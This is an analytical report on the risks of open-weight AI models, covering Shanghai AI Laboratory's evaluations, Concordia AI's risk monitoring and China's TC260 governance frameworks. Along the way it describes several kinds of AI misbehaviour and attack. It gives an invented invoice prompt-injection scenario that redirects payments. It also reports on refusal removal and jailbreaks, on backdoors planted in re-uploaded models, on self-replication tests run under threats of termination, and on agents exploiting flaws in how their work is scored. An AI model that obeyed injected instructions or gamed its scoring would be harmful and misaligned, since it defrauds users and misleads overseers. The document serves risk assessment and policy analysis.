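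The list includes only versions that the developers had published or hosted themselves, and none with its refusals removed, so the ratings are best read as results for the models as released. Such a result describes the product people can use if the model is closed, but only one version among many for each of the 13 open-weight models. How much this matters varies by area.

### Cyber offence

The laboratory gave the models two kinds of task. In capture-the-flag challenges, a common exercise in security training, a model has to break into a server and find a hidden piece of text. In the autonomous attack test, it has to write a working exploit for a given software vulnerability without human help. In July 2025, no model did well enough to cross the yellow line.

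Version 1.5 of the report, from February 2026, describes tests in which models worked as agents on challenges from the CyBench benchmark, with access to the tools of a standard operating system for security testing. Models with better general reasoning did better. They solved easy and moderately hard challenges quickly, but consistently failed those that required long planning or complex analysis of a program without its source code. When a first attempt failed, they usually could not find the error or change their approach.

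Removing refusals would probably not have changed these results much, because capture-the-flag challenges are legal exercises and the models failed at them for lack of skill. Other modifications are a bigger concern, because better scaffolding or more training can fix weaknesses like poor recovery from errors, and anyone with the weights can attempt both. Users of a closed model can also build scaffolding around it, but they can train it only if the developer sells that service.

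The laboratory treats the capture-the-flag score as a measure of uplift for human attackers, but the score is weak evidence of uplift because no humans took part. A model might save an expert several hours of work on a challenge it can't solve alone, or solve a challenge and still be of little use to a novice who doesn't know what to ask for.

To test fully autonomous attacks, version 1.5 added 17 complex scenarios to the laboratory's own benchmark, PACEbench, which now has 32 separate environments. The benchmark tests whether a model can carry out an entire attack, from scouting the target to reaching its goal, and adapt to defences, which is closer to a real attack than solving a single puzzle. The laboratory only tested models available by 31 January 2026, so the weaknesses it found can't be used to judge DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3.

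### Biology and chemistry

The 2025 report's conclusions were least certain in this area. The laboratory gave models three tasks. In the first, models had to find mistakes in laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. The other two tested what models knew about hazardous biology and chemistry, how well they reasoned about it, and how often they refused to give such information.

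The protocol task is the most informative about weapons. Written instructions for an experiment are often easy to get, but a beginner whose experiment fails may not know why. A model that finds the mistake makes up for some of the beginner's lack of experience. But a good score does not show that the beginner would succeed, because they also need equipment, materials and manual skill.

The laboratory could not rule out the yellow zone for most models, and concluded that it would need detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment to say more. Threat modelling means working out who might attempt an attack, which steps would stop them, and whether the model helps with those steps. Most of the models showed too much knowledge for the laboratory to call them safe, but it had not connected this knowledge to a realistic path to a weapon. The result leaves open whether 2025's models were in the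 yellow zone, and it would be wrong to cite it as a finding that they were.

Refusals complicate this further. The laboratory tested both knowledge and refusals, and only the knowledge is sure to remain after someone modifies an open-weight model. If a model refuses a share *r* of hazardous questions and answers a share *k* of the rest correctly, a user gets a correct hazardous answer to (1 − *r*) × *k* of them. Here are two invented models:

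| | Refuses | Correct when it answers | Correct hazardous answers as released | With refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 80% | 8% | 80% |
| Model B | 10% | 30% | 27% | 30% |

As released, B gives out more than three times as much hazardous information as A. If someone removes the refusals, A is much more dangerous, assuming the removal leaves the model's knowledge intact. The as-released column is the better guide to what users can get if both models are closed, but the last column matters more if both have public weights. In that case, a rating that gave A credit for its refusals would rank the two models in the wrong order.

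This does not mean that the true ratings of the DeepSeek and Qwen models were worse than the laboratory reported, since it had not ruled out the yellow zone for most models. But later evidence could move an open-weight model into the green zone only if it came from what the model knows or from a test of a modified version.

### Self-replication

In this test, an AI agent must set up a working copy of itself on another machine without human supervision, including the weights, the application's code and the software needed to run them. Most models stayed in the green zone, and several reasoning models were in the yellow.

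Public weights might matter a great deal to the risk that a model copies itself. An agent built on an open-weight model can download the weights from a public site, whereas a closed model would first have to get its weights out of the developer's data centre, which is the hardest step.

Tse and colleagues nevertheless exclude loss of control, the framework's category for such dangers, from their open-weight framework. They find no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases this risk, and say they will add the category if such evidence appears. One argument for excluding it is that another copy of a public model adds little risk when thousands of people can already set one up. An argument against is that people can shut down the copies they know about, but an agent that spreads by itself might leave copies that nobody is looking for. No test has settled this, so the exclusion is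 reasonable only provisionally.

Open and closed models are also hard to compare in this area because outside laboratories don't have the closed models' weights. A laboratory can give an agent built on Qwen the real Qwen weights to copy, but it would have to use a stand-in for Claude or o4-mini. The test can show whether a closed model is able to make a copy, but not whether it could get hold of its own weights.

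For version 1.5, the laboratory added a scenario in which the agent has limited resources and faces repeated threats of termination. This tests whether pressure makes a model more likely to copy itself. For an open-weight model, how likely it is to do so without being told matters less than whether it can, because whoever runs it can instruct it to replicate.

### What version 1.5 adds

The update gives open-weight models more prominence. The laboratory lists their growing use as one of four reasons for revising the report. It cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models. Open-weight models handled about a third of its traffic in late 2025. This figure leaves out people who run models on their own machines.

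Seven of the 13 models in version 1.5 have public weights. Five of these come from Chinese developers that were absent in 2025: Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, Zhipu's GLM-4.7, and models from ByteDance, MiniMax and Tencent. The other two are a large Qwen 3 model and Google's Gemma 3. The introduction to the list still mentions DeepSeek, but the list contains no DeepSeek model.

The new selection allows a fairer comparison of open and closed models because it includes both kinds from Alibaba (an open-weight model and the closed Qwen3-max) and ByteDance (the open-weight Seed-OSS and the closed Doubao). Comparing models from the same company removes some of the differences between developers that made the 2025 results harder to interpret, but not all of them, since companies tend to keep their strongest models closed.

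The update is less useful for tracking the ratings over time. No model appears in both reports, and the overview table in version 1.5 omits the risk-zone column that the 2025 table had. The abstract and introduction also describe the new findings without assigning zones, so they do not show whether open-weight models have moved closer to a red line.

Version 1.5 covers cyber offence, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. It leaves out biology and chemistry, so the threat modelling that the laboratory called for in 2025 is still missing, and Kimi K2 and GLM-4.7 have no rating in the area where the older models' ratings were most in doubt. The omission also limits comparison with the International AI Safety Report, in which biological weapons are one of the main reasons for concern about open weights. Newer Chinese evidence has to come from Concordia AI's monitoring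 platform, which covers both subjects, according to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*.

In one new experiment on the effects of modifying a model, the laboratory studied "emergent misalignment", in which training on a small amount of bad data makes a model dishonest in unrelated subjects. It found that contaminating 1–5% of the data was enough to cause this. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model on 10,000 customer conversations could therefore cause the problem with 100 to 500 bad ones, perhaps without noticing.

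This comes closer to a test of a modified model than anything in the 2025 ratings, but it shows how a well-meaning company can damage a model by accident. How much help with a cyberattack or a toxin a malicious user could get by deliberately fine-tuning a model remains untested here. The finding also applies to closed models that customers can fine-tune.

The laboratory also examined agents that change their own behaviour as they add to their memory and create tools. Some learned to exploit flaws in how their work was scored, and some reused unsafe tools. The laboratory found no clear decline in safety in a separate study of agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

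Version 1.5 is the latest report on the project's website, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. The site also offers DeepSight, a pair of tools for testing models and diagnosing the causes of unsafe behaviour, with more than 25 datasets. DeepSight could help with open-weight models in particular, because a company that fine-tunes one can use the tools to check its own version.

### Controlled deployment of a public model

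The laboratory requires stronger mitigations and controlled deployment for a model in the yellow zone. In 2025 it put most models there for persuasion. Only five of the 18 models were closed, so if the laboratory tested all 18 for persuasion, at least ten were in the yellow zone and at least five of those had public weights. People could already download those five or more models when the laboratory announced its ratings.

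Suppose a group wants to use one such model to write thousands of personalised political messages under false names. According to Tse and colleagues, version 2.0 of the framework has three main tools for the yellow zone: checking who the users are, restricting the model's inputs and outputs, and overseeing where and how people deploy it.

The developer can apply all three on its own service, but the group can go to another company that hosts the same model. That company could adopt the same rules, but a rating published by the developer would not require it to.

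The group could also run the model itself. None of the three tools would then apply, and the group could leave out any watermark identifying the messages as AI-generated. A hosting site could require identification before a download, but this would not affect people who already have the file.

The effect of the remaining controls depends on who wants to misuse the model. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced organisations. Controls on hosting services mostly affect ordinary users, and they lose even that effect if a professional team publishes a stripped version small enough for ordinary users to run.

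Once the weights are public, "controlled deployment" can only mean control over the services that choose to cooperate. Before release, a developer that finds its model in the yellow zone can still control who has access, by hosting the model, letting selected researchers examine it, or limiting downloads to approved users. Limited downloads are the riskiest of these options because one approved user could make the weights public by leaking them.

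Tse and colleagues describe a staged release of this kind at Z.ai, which co-wrote their framework. For GLM-5.3, the company first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access and offered it as a service. Z.ai published the full weights after completing its safety evaluations and preparations.

In their table, the last step, full publication, belongs to the green zone, and a model qualifies only if maliciously modified versions would also be acceptable. A staged release gives the developer time to test this, so publication should depend on the results rather than a fixed date. If the model is still in the yellow zone when testing ends, the weights should stay restricted, however carefully the company handled the earlier stages.

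Even for models that were already public, hosts could use the July 2025 ratings when setting their rules, companies building on the models could learn about the risks, and developers could consider the ratings when deciding what to do with their next models.

### Which mitigations survive

In version 1.5 the laboratory also proposes ways to reduce the risks it tests for. Whether they work for open weights depends largely on whose cooperation they need:

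| Mitigation | Effect when someone else runs the model |
|---|---|
| Repeated simulated attacks to find and repair flaws in computer systems | Still protects the repaired systems |
| Training a model to resist manipulation | Stays in the weights unless later training undoes it |
| Removing misaligned examples from training data | Benefits the original model, but others can add bad examples |
| Safety reminders in an agent's instructions | Disappear if the operator deletes them |
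| Identity checks, filters and oversight of deployment | Apply only on services that use them |

The simulated attacks are the most robust of these. In the laboratory's method, called RvB, a "red team" attacks a system and a "blue team" repairs it, over many rounds. The laboratory reports that this raised the success rate of repairs. A hospital that has fixed a flaw in its network is protected from that flaw no matter which model an attacker uses, so the method increases what Tse and colleagues call societal resilience. But it can only help organisations that install the repairs, and attackers with the same models can also search for flaws.

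Training a model against manipulation reduced the shift in its opinions under persuasion by up to 62.36%, without degrading its general abilities. This safeguard protects operators, who usually don't want strangers to manipulate their customer-service agents, so they have a reason to keep it. Criminals, by contrast, have a strong incentive to remove refusals. Training against manipulation does nothing to stop the group with the political messages, which targets people rather than models.

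Reducing the share of misaligned examples in the training data made models slightly but measurably more honest. Developers of open-weight models should still do this to limit the spread of defects. But the laboratory also found that training data with only 1–5% bad examples can cause dishonesty, so the next company to fine-tune the model can easily undo the benefit.

Safety reminders gave only superficial protection in the laboratory's own experiments, even though nobody was trying to remove them. They are a poor basis for moving any model out of the yellow zone, especially an open-weight model, whose instructions anyone can rewrite.

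Tse and colleagues mention two techniques that might make controlled deployment of distributed weights possible. A developer could train selected capabilities into separate modules and leave out the dangerous ones when it publishes the rest. So far researchers have shown this only at small scale. The developer could also encrypt the parameters so that the model runs only after an authorised decryption step, but nobody has demonstrated this for a frontier model. Encryption would give the developer back some control, but a model that needs the developer's permission to run would lose the openness that makes open weights useful to a university or a company with confidential data.

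## What does Concordia AI's monitoring show about open and closed models?

In the first results from Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, published in November 2025, open-weight and closed models had similar scores for dangerous capability and safety, except in biology. But the safety scores largely measure refusals, which a malicious user of an open-weight model can remove. Setting those scores aside makes the results look worse for open-weight models.

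### How the platform scores a model

The first edition covered models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It scored them in four domains: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Concordia AI argues that the platform is needed because developers assess their own models without a common standard or independent checks, and most outside tests are one-offs that can't show whether risks are rising.

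In each domain, a model gets a Capability Score for skills that could cause harm and a Safety Score for its safeguards and honesty. The Risk Index combines the two, so a capable model with weak safeguards gets a high index. The main findings of the first edition draw on these benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Type |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge useful for cyberattacks | Capability |
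| CyberSecEval2-VulnerabilityExploit | Exploiting software flaws | Capability |
| CyBench | Capture-the-flag challenges | Capability |
| BioLP-Bench | Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | Capability |
| LAB-Bench (two parts) | Planning DNA cloning experiments; understanding DNA and protein sequences | Capability |
| WMDP-Chem | Knowledge relevant to chemical weapons | Capability |
| SciKnowEval and SOSBench | Refusing harmful questions about biology or chemistry | Safety |
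| StrongReject | Resisting 31 methods of jailbreaking (getting around refusals with specially written prompts) | Safety |
| MASK | Honesty | Safety |

The monitoring includes MASK because dishonesty may be an early sign of loss of control. A dishonest model might mislead people about its abilities or what it is doing.

The Risk Index is a test score and does not estimate the probability of harm, so a model whose index doubles is not necessarily twice as likely to cause a catastrophe.

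### The first results

Concordia AI tracked the highest Risk Index that any model had reached in each domain. Over the year, this record rose by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control.

A record like this can never fall. If three successive models score 40, 52 and 45, the record rises from 40 to 52 and stays there, even though the third model is safer than the second. This would be misleading for closed models, because a developer can withdraw the one that scored 52. It suits open-weight models better, because people can keep using the second model after its developer publishes the third.

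The best scores on the cyber benchmarks rose sharply during the year:

| Benchmark | Best score a year earlier | Best score in the first edition |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | 68.9 | 88.0 |
| CyberSecEval2-VulnerabilityExploit | 55.4 | 91.7 |
| CyBench | 25.0 | 40.0 |

Models did much better on the tests of knowledge and of exploiting single flaws than on CyBench. This fits Shanghai AI Laboratory's finding that models consistently failed challenges that required long planning.

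In biology, four models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, did better than human experts at finding mistakes in protocols, and two, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, did better on cloning scenarios. GPT-5 scored 71.5 on DNA and protein sequences, close to the experts' 79. o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 are all closed, though open-weight models may have caught up since.

Chemistry changed least. Scores on WMDP-Chem rose slightly and differed little between models, and refusal rates barely improved.

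The safety benchmarks showed large differences between models:

| Benchmark | Models with strong results | Models with weak results |
|---|---|---|
| SciKnowEval (biology) | 40% refused more than 80% of harmful questions | 35% refused fewer than 50% |
| SOSBench (biology) | 15% refused more than 80% | 35% refused fewer than 20% |
| SOSBench (chemistry) | 30% refused more than 80% | 25% refused fewer than 40% |
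| StrongReject | 40% scored above 80 | 20% scored below 60 |
| MASK | Four models scored above 80 | 30% scored below 50 |

On SciKnowEval, one of the two biology benchmarks, 40% of models refused more than four in five harmful questions. Only 15% did so on the other, SOSBench. A model's Safety Score therefore depends heavily on which harmful questions the testers ask.

The weakest models refused fewer than one in five harmful biology questions on SOSBench. Someone who wants a harmful answer from such a model can usually get one just by asking, so it makes little difference to them whether its weights are public.

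### Open-weight models against closed ones

Concordia AI found that the most capable models were mostly closed. Across the wider field, open-weight and closed models had similar capability and safety, except that open-weight models scored notably lower in biology.

The exception could mean that open-weight models had weaker biology capabilities, weaker safeguards, or both. Weaker capabilities would be good news, especially if developers had kept hazardous material out of the training data. Weaker safeguards would mostly matter for casual misuse, because a determined user could remove stronger ones.

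Developers also differed widely where open and closed models were similar overall. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had low Risk Indices in all four domains throughout the year, and only these two families consistently scored above 80 on StrongReject. The newest versions of xAI's Grok were also closed, but Grok models showed a sharp increase in loss-of-control risk.

The index for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose early in the year and then fell in cyber offence, biology and chemistry, while the index for Tencent's Hunyuan models rose steeply in biology. Developers of open-weight models can publish versions with a lower index than earlier ones, but it matters how they lowered it. A Qwen model could score lower because it knows less about pathogens or because it refuses more questions about them, and modifying the model might remove the refusals without restoring the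 knowledge.

In the first edition, models trained to reason step by step were much more capable than other models but only about as safe. This gap between capability and safety matters more for open-weight models, because modifying them is more likely to weaken their safeguards than their capabilities.

### Setting the safety score to zero

A simple calculation shows how much of a low index can depend on refusals. Suppose both scores run from 0 to 100, and the index is the Capability Score multiplied by the share of safety that is missing:

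Risk = Capability × (1 − Safety ÷ 100)

This formula is a simplified illustration. Concordia AI's own index may weigh the two scores differently, and the models below are invented.

A capable model with strong refusals might score 80 for capability and 90 for safety. Its index is 80 × 0.1 = 8. If someone removes all its safeguards without reducing its capability, the index rises to 80 × 1 = 80.

The size of the jump depends on the formula. If the index instead averaged the Capability Score and the missing safety, it would only double, from (80 + 10) ÷ 2 = 45 to (80 + 100) ÷ 2 = 90. But any index that gives credit for safety will rise when the safety disappears, and most for the models that got the most credit.

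The same calculation shows why a falling index can be misleading. Suppose a developer publishes one model in spring and a better one in autumn:

| | Capability | Safety | Index as released | Index with safety at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring model | 60 | 40 | 36 | 60 |
| Autumn model | 75 | 80 | 15 | 75 |
| Change | +25% | +100% | −58% | +25% |

If the developer hosts both models and keeps the weights private, the drop from 36 to 15 is a real improvement. People who want to misuse the autumn model have to get past its refusals, and the developer can withdraw the spring model. If the weights are public, a malicious user can remove the autumn model's refusals and get a more capable assistant than the spring model. The spring model also remains available to anyone who finds it easier to modify.

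Capability Scores would show whether real families whose index rose and then fell, such as DeepSeek and Qwen, follow this pattern. If a family's Capability Score in biology fell along with its index, the newer models are less useful to a malicious user. If the score kept rising, safeguards caused the fall in the index.

Concordia AI also identified a "Risk Pareto Frontier", the models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. Most of them were reasoning models. The frontier doesn't depend on how the index weighs the two scores, but it does depend on the safety scores. If every open-weight model had a safety score of zero, a closed model with any safeguards would be on the frontier only if it were more capable than the best open-weight model.

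### Is zero realistic?

A safety score of zero is a worst case that an attacker may not reach. *Guardrails Under Test*, a commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy, discusses "abliteration", the removal of a model's capacity to refuse. The result is uncertain on the largest models, and in many cases the procedure can damage the model.

Removing a model's refusals would have to damage its capability severely to avoid raising the index. In the first example above, the model had an index of 8 as released. If removing its refusals also destroyed a quarter of its capability, the index would still rise to 60. If it destroyed half, the index would rise to 40. The index would stay at or below 8 only if the model lost at least 90% of its capability. For a model with weaker refusals, a smaller loss would be enough, because removing them raises the index less.

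Modification can also make a model better at a particular task. The Combating Terrorism Center notes that a small, specialised model routinely beats a large general one in a narrow field, at a fraction of the cost. Another technique, distillation, passes most of a large model's skill to a smaller model that can run on cheaper computers. A group that wanted help with one kind of attack could therefore end up with a model that is more useful for that attack and cheaper to run than the original model the platform scored.

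The original model's Capability Score can also be too low because of refusals. If a model refuses to answer a question in a capability test, testers may have to count the answer as wrong. Better refusals could then lower the Capability Score as well as raise the Safety Score, even though the knowledge is still in the weights. Testers would have to remove the refusals first to measure that knowledge.

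The Safety Score may also depend on how testers access a model. Many people use open-weight models through a service, often the developer's own. If testers do the same, the score may reflect filters that the provider runs on its servers. That is fair for a closed model, because an attacker faces the same filters. But an open-weight model would get credit for safeguards that a downloaded copy doesn't have.

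Even when nobody has modified a model's refusals, they protect an open-weight model less well than a closed one, because only a company hosting the model can notice failed attacks and block further attempts. The Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* says that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, that implies about a 7% chance of success per attempt and a 99.9% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

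The same update describes "defence-in-depth", in which developers combine safeguards in training, deployment and monitoring so that one can catch what another misses. A downloaded copy comes with only the training safeguards, so a high StrongReject score is more valuable for a hosted model, where an attacker who jailbreaks the model must still get past the other safeguards.

As-released scores are still useful for open-weight models because most people never modify their copy. The scores show how exposed these people are to harmful answers and how much casual misuse is likely.

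### The 2026 editions

On 29 May, Concordia AI published its report for the first quarter of 2026. The main result was that safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control was stagnating.

For open-weight models, the improvement in misuse safeguards is worth less than it sounds, since better refusals may only slow criminals down.

Loss of control is different because hardly anyone wants an agent that lies to them. A company that downloads a model for customer service has no reason to make it less honest, and will usually keep whatever honesty its developer trained into it. Setting the safety score to zero would therefore be too pessimistic for most users in this domain, although fine-tuning can make a model less honest by accident. For the same reason, the stagnation matters as much for ordinary users of open-weight models as for users of closed ones.

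On 19 July 2026, Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In an update on 12 August, it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a "key threshold".

This increase is far larger than any in the first edition, where the biggest rise over a year was 50%. Models became much more capable in 2026, which could explain a large part of it. But the announcement came less than a month after the new version, and a change in benchmarks or scoring can move an index even when the models stay the same. The increase is good evidence of growing risk only if Concordia AI scored the older and newer models in the same way.

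The announcement's headline does not identify the models that crossed the threshold, so it is not evidence that open-weight models in particular became more dangerous. It also matters which score the threshold applies to. If it were an index of 40 on the simplified scale above, the autumn model would be below it at 15, but a stripped copy would be above it at 75. A threshold on capability alone would treat both the same, which makes it the better warning for open weights.

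### Concordia AI's own standard for open weights

The strongest criticism of using as-released scores for open-weight models comes partly from Concordia AI itself. Under the framework by Tse and colleagues, five of whose eight contributors are from Concordia AI, only worst-case testing is adequate for these models. By that standard, a low Risk Index that depends on refusals is not enough to justify publishing a model's weights.

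This is not quite a contradiction, because the framework and the platform have different purposes. The framework is for a developer deciding whether to release one model, who can spend weeks trying to break it. The platform compares models from many developers, and outsiders can't modify the weights of the closed ones, so running the same prompts on every model is the only practical way to compare them on equal terms.

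Concordia AI could give a better picture of open weights by adding to this comparison a ranking of open-weight models by capability alone, since it already scores capability and safety separately. It could also track the highest Capability Score among open-weight models. A new open-weight model that exceeded that score would warrant a modified-model test, even if its Risk Index was low.

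## What do Chinese safety standards say about openly released models?

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has become more explicit about the dangers of open models with each edition of its *AI Safety Governance Framework*. In 2024 it mentioned open source only as something to encourage. In 2026 it wrote that people can remove the safeguards of open-source models and that nobody can repair every copy. But the framework is not binding, and its countermeasures have developed more slowly than its description of the risks.

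### Version 1.0: flaws that pass from model to model

The first edition, from September 2024, has no entry for open-source models. In the closest passage of the official English text, which SESEC republished, TC260 warned that security flaws in a foundation model, a large general model that others adapt, would pass to the "downstream models" built on it. The warning also applies to closed models, since some of their developers sell fine-tuning as a service.

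In 2024, TC260 mentioned open source only among its measures for supply-chain security. It proposed open-sourcing AI technologies and jointly developing chips, frameworks and software. It worried that other countries would use export restrictions to cut off chips, software and tools. Open source helps because a foreign government can't take back a copy that Chinese companies already have. An openly released model that turns out to be dangerous can't be taken back either, but TC260 did not make that point at the time.

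In Version 1.0, TC260 also warned that someone could steal a model's parameters, infringing intellectual property and exposing business secrets. It did not discuss what people might do with parameters that the owner releases openly.

### Version 2.0: two hazards of open models

The second edition of China's AI Safety Governance Framework came out on 15 September 2025, with Alibaba among its contributors. Small open-source models had made it easier to start building with AI, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists this among the developments that prompted the new edition. Sheehan and Singer call the second edition the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open weights.

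TC260 named two hazards. The first is defect propagation, which it had already described in 2024 without mentioning open source. The second, which was new, is that open-source foundation models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'".

In an invented example of defect propagation, a developer publishes a base model that too readily follows instructions hidden in documents. A software firm downloads the model, fine-tunes it to read invoices and sells it to an accounting company. The accounting company connects the model to its clients' payment systems. A fraudster then sends one client an invoice with an instruction in white text to change a supplier's bank account number. The model changes the number, and the client's payment to the supplier goes to the fraudster.

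In version 2.0, TC260 warned that defects could grow as well as spread, and the example shows one way a defect can grow. The flaw could do little more than spoil a summary in the original model, but it became expensive when the accounting company gave the model access to payments.

Even if the developer corrects the base model, the client is still exposed until several others act. The software firm has to learn of the problem and will usually have to repeat its fine-tuning, because its version is a separate set of weights. The accounting company then has to install the new version, and the client may have to accept an update. If four in five organisations act at each of the three steps, the correction reaches only about 51% of clients (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Some firms will also have a reason to wait, because the corrected model might read invoices less accurately.

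Suppose a criminal gang downloads the same model, removes the refusals, trains it further on thousands of successful scam messages, and rents out the result to other criminals. The gang benefits from the model's ability to write persuasive text, which the developer intended, and doesn't need the flaw that the fraudster used. It also has no reason to install a safer version, and a more capable one would give it a better starting point.

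The gang's ability to remove the refusals could be called a flaw, but users can't avoid it by choosing a better model. Researchers from the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI tested 21 open-weight models and showed that all of them could be modified to bypass their protections (*Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, University of Waterloo).

The two hazards therefore call for different measures. To protect the accounting company's clients, somebody has to find the flaw, announce it and persuade everyone along the chain to update. None of this stops the gang. The developer can limit what the gang gets only before publishing the model, by leaving out dangerous skills or keeping the weights private. After that, stopping the gang is up to the police, banks that block suspicious payments, and the people who receive the messages.

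### The countermeasures in version 1.0

At the end of version 1.0, TC260 matched each risk to technical countermeasures. For flaws that spread through model reuse, the two it listed were preventing tampering with a model while it runs and ensuring that AI systems follow the law when they output sensitive data. Neither would have helped the accounting company, because nobody had tampered with the model and it had the flaw from the start.

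Other measures in the document would have helped more. TC260 asked service providers to review developers' statements of responsibility, so that they can trace responsibility back through every model they build on. It also asked for a system for sharing information about vulnerabilities, and for timely repairs to the software that AI systems use. If the software firm had told the accounting company which base model it used, the accounting company could have checked whether a newly announced flaw affected its product.

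Version 1.0 offers little, however, on four measures that matter for open weights:

| Measure | Nearest provision in version 1.0 | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation before release | Developers should run regular safety and security tests, and check that products are ready for their target markets | Publication of weights as a separate decision |
| Tests of modified models | Developers should evaluate how well products tolerate outside interference | Deliberate removal of safeguards |
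| Limits on release | Models provided abroad must comply with export controls | A limit based on what a model can do |
| Duties on hosting platforms | Platforms that bring together many models should detect and reduce risks, so that attacks on them do not affect the models | Checking for malicious models or removing them |

The provision on platforms protects models from attackers. It doesn't protect the gang's victims, because a site could comply fully and still distribute the gang's version of the model.

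To address misuse, TC260 asked developers to remove functions that people might abuse, restrict services to their intended purpose, and trace how people use AI systems. A company that only publishes weights can still remove functions before release, but the other two measures require someone to host the model.

One countermeasure remains in place after a model is published. Developers should exclude sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from their training data. Sheehan and Singer note that TC260 proposed the same measure in version 2.0. It would not stop the gang's scams, which depend on ordinary language skills. TC260 also warned in 2025 that extremists could acquire knowledge of weapons through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers.

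### Carnegie's criticism of version 2.0

Sheehan and Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, call the technical response to open-source risks in version 2.0 "unsatisfying". TC260 proposed strengthening "the assessment of security flaws propagation from foundation models and open-source models". Sheehan and Singer still consider it significant that TC260 acknowledged the misuse of open-source models at all.

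The criticism is fair. An assessment might have shown the software firm that its invoice model had inherited a flaw, which would have improved on the 2024 countermeasures. But the proposal does not specify who should do the assessment or fix any flaws. It also covers only defect propagation. Even if a thorough assessment found no flaws in the base model that other models could inherit, the gang could still train a malicious model from it.

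Other parts of version 2.0 also help with defects. Its governance measures, as listed by Geopolitechs, include open-source and supply-chain security and checks for vulnerabilities in third-party tools before a product goes into use. These measures also concern the safety of companies that build on open-source components, and they offer little protection to the victims of a malicious model.

Version 2.0 also introduced a grading system. SESEC explains that the system has five levels, from low to extremely serious risk, and takes into account where people use an AI system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. TC260 kept these three factors in the principles of version 3.0.

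The grading system is hard to apply to a decision about publishing weights. If a school uses a model to mark essays and a power company uses the same model to help run its grid, the two uses should get different grades. When releasing the weights, the developer can estimate the model's intelligence but doesn't know who will use it or on what scale. The three factors also don't include whether anyone can download the model. The grades can therefore give the power company a reason to take more care than the school, but they are little help in judging whether the developer should have published the weights.

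### What version 3.0 adds

TC260 released the third edition on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the drafters included the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the data and technology support centre of the Cyberspace Administration, which guided the work.

The most important passage on open models is in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), in an entry about unreliable safety mechanisms. TC260 writes that people may remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms of open-source models, and that it is impossible to update and repair these models everywhere.

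This sentence applies to both of the 2025 hazards. The gang can train its malicious model because it can remove the refusals, and the accounting company's clients remain exposed because the developer can't repair every copy. In 2024 TC260 classified the spread of flaws as a risk of using AI, but it now lists weak open-source safeguards among the risks inherent in the technology. This describes the problem better, since the safeguards can be removed as soon as the developer publishes the weights, however the model is later used.

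In the same entry, TC260 criticises closed models because their developers alone design the safety mechanisms, using rules that are not transparent. It also says that outsiders find the mechanisms difficult to audit, that users can't adjust them, and that they account poorly for context. For example, a closed model might refuse a hospital's legitimate question about a poison, and the hospital would have no way to change this.

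TC260 doesn't rank the shortcomings of the two kinds of model, but those of closed models are easier to fix. A closed model's developer can let auditors in or offer the hospital different settings even years after release, whereas an open-weight model's developer can't restore the refusals in the gang's copy. The two lists also make it easy to miss a trade-off: the hospital can adjust an open-weight model's safeguards for the same reason that the gang can remove them.

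Version 3.0 also mentions attackers who alter a model's weights directly or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. TC260 does not limit this risk to open-source models, but an attacker could, for example, download a popular one, add a backdoor and upload the result under a similar name. Correcting the original model would not help anyone who had downloaded the altered copy.

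Open models are not the main subject of the new edition, version 3.0. Wen Yuheng of China University of Political Science and Law said in a television interview that it pays more attention to AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. TC260 gave agents a separate risk management framework in an appendix of about nine pages.

### Does version 3.0 answer the criticism?

Version 3.0 goes beyond calling for better assessment. In the same television interview, which 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) reproduced, the interviewer from state broadcaster CCTV said the new framework strengthens the security of the open-source ecosystem and prohibits certain acts in downloading and using open-source models. The interviewer called these prohibitions red lines but did not list them.

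Prohibitions on downloading and use target the people who receive a model. They could affect a software firm, which has a reputation and customers to lose, but another prohibition in a voluntary document is unlikely to deter a criminal gang that is already breaking the law. Requiring a developer to test its model with the safeguards removed before publishing it would be more useful against the gang, because the results could lead the developer to keep the weights private.

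When asked how to balance safety and innovation, Wen said safety measures should be stricter when the risk is higher. For open-weight models, this principle works only if somebody measures the risk before release, because the developer can't tighten safeguards on other people's copies afterwards.

The tests may not be ready either. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the data and technology support centre that helped draft version 3.0, told Chinese state television after its release that China urgently needs regular professional tests for backdoors in open-source components and for the strength of safety guardrails (CNR, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026). TC260 had called for stronger assessment of open-source flaws a year earlier, so Wang's remark suggests that much of that work had still not been done.

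His remark is about regular testing of components in general, including ordinary software as well as models. Individual laboratories do run tests. Even so, it matters that the criticism comes from a body that worked on the framework.

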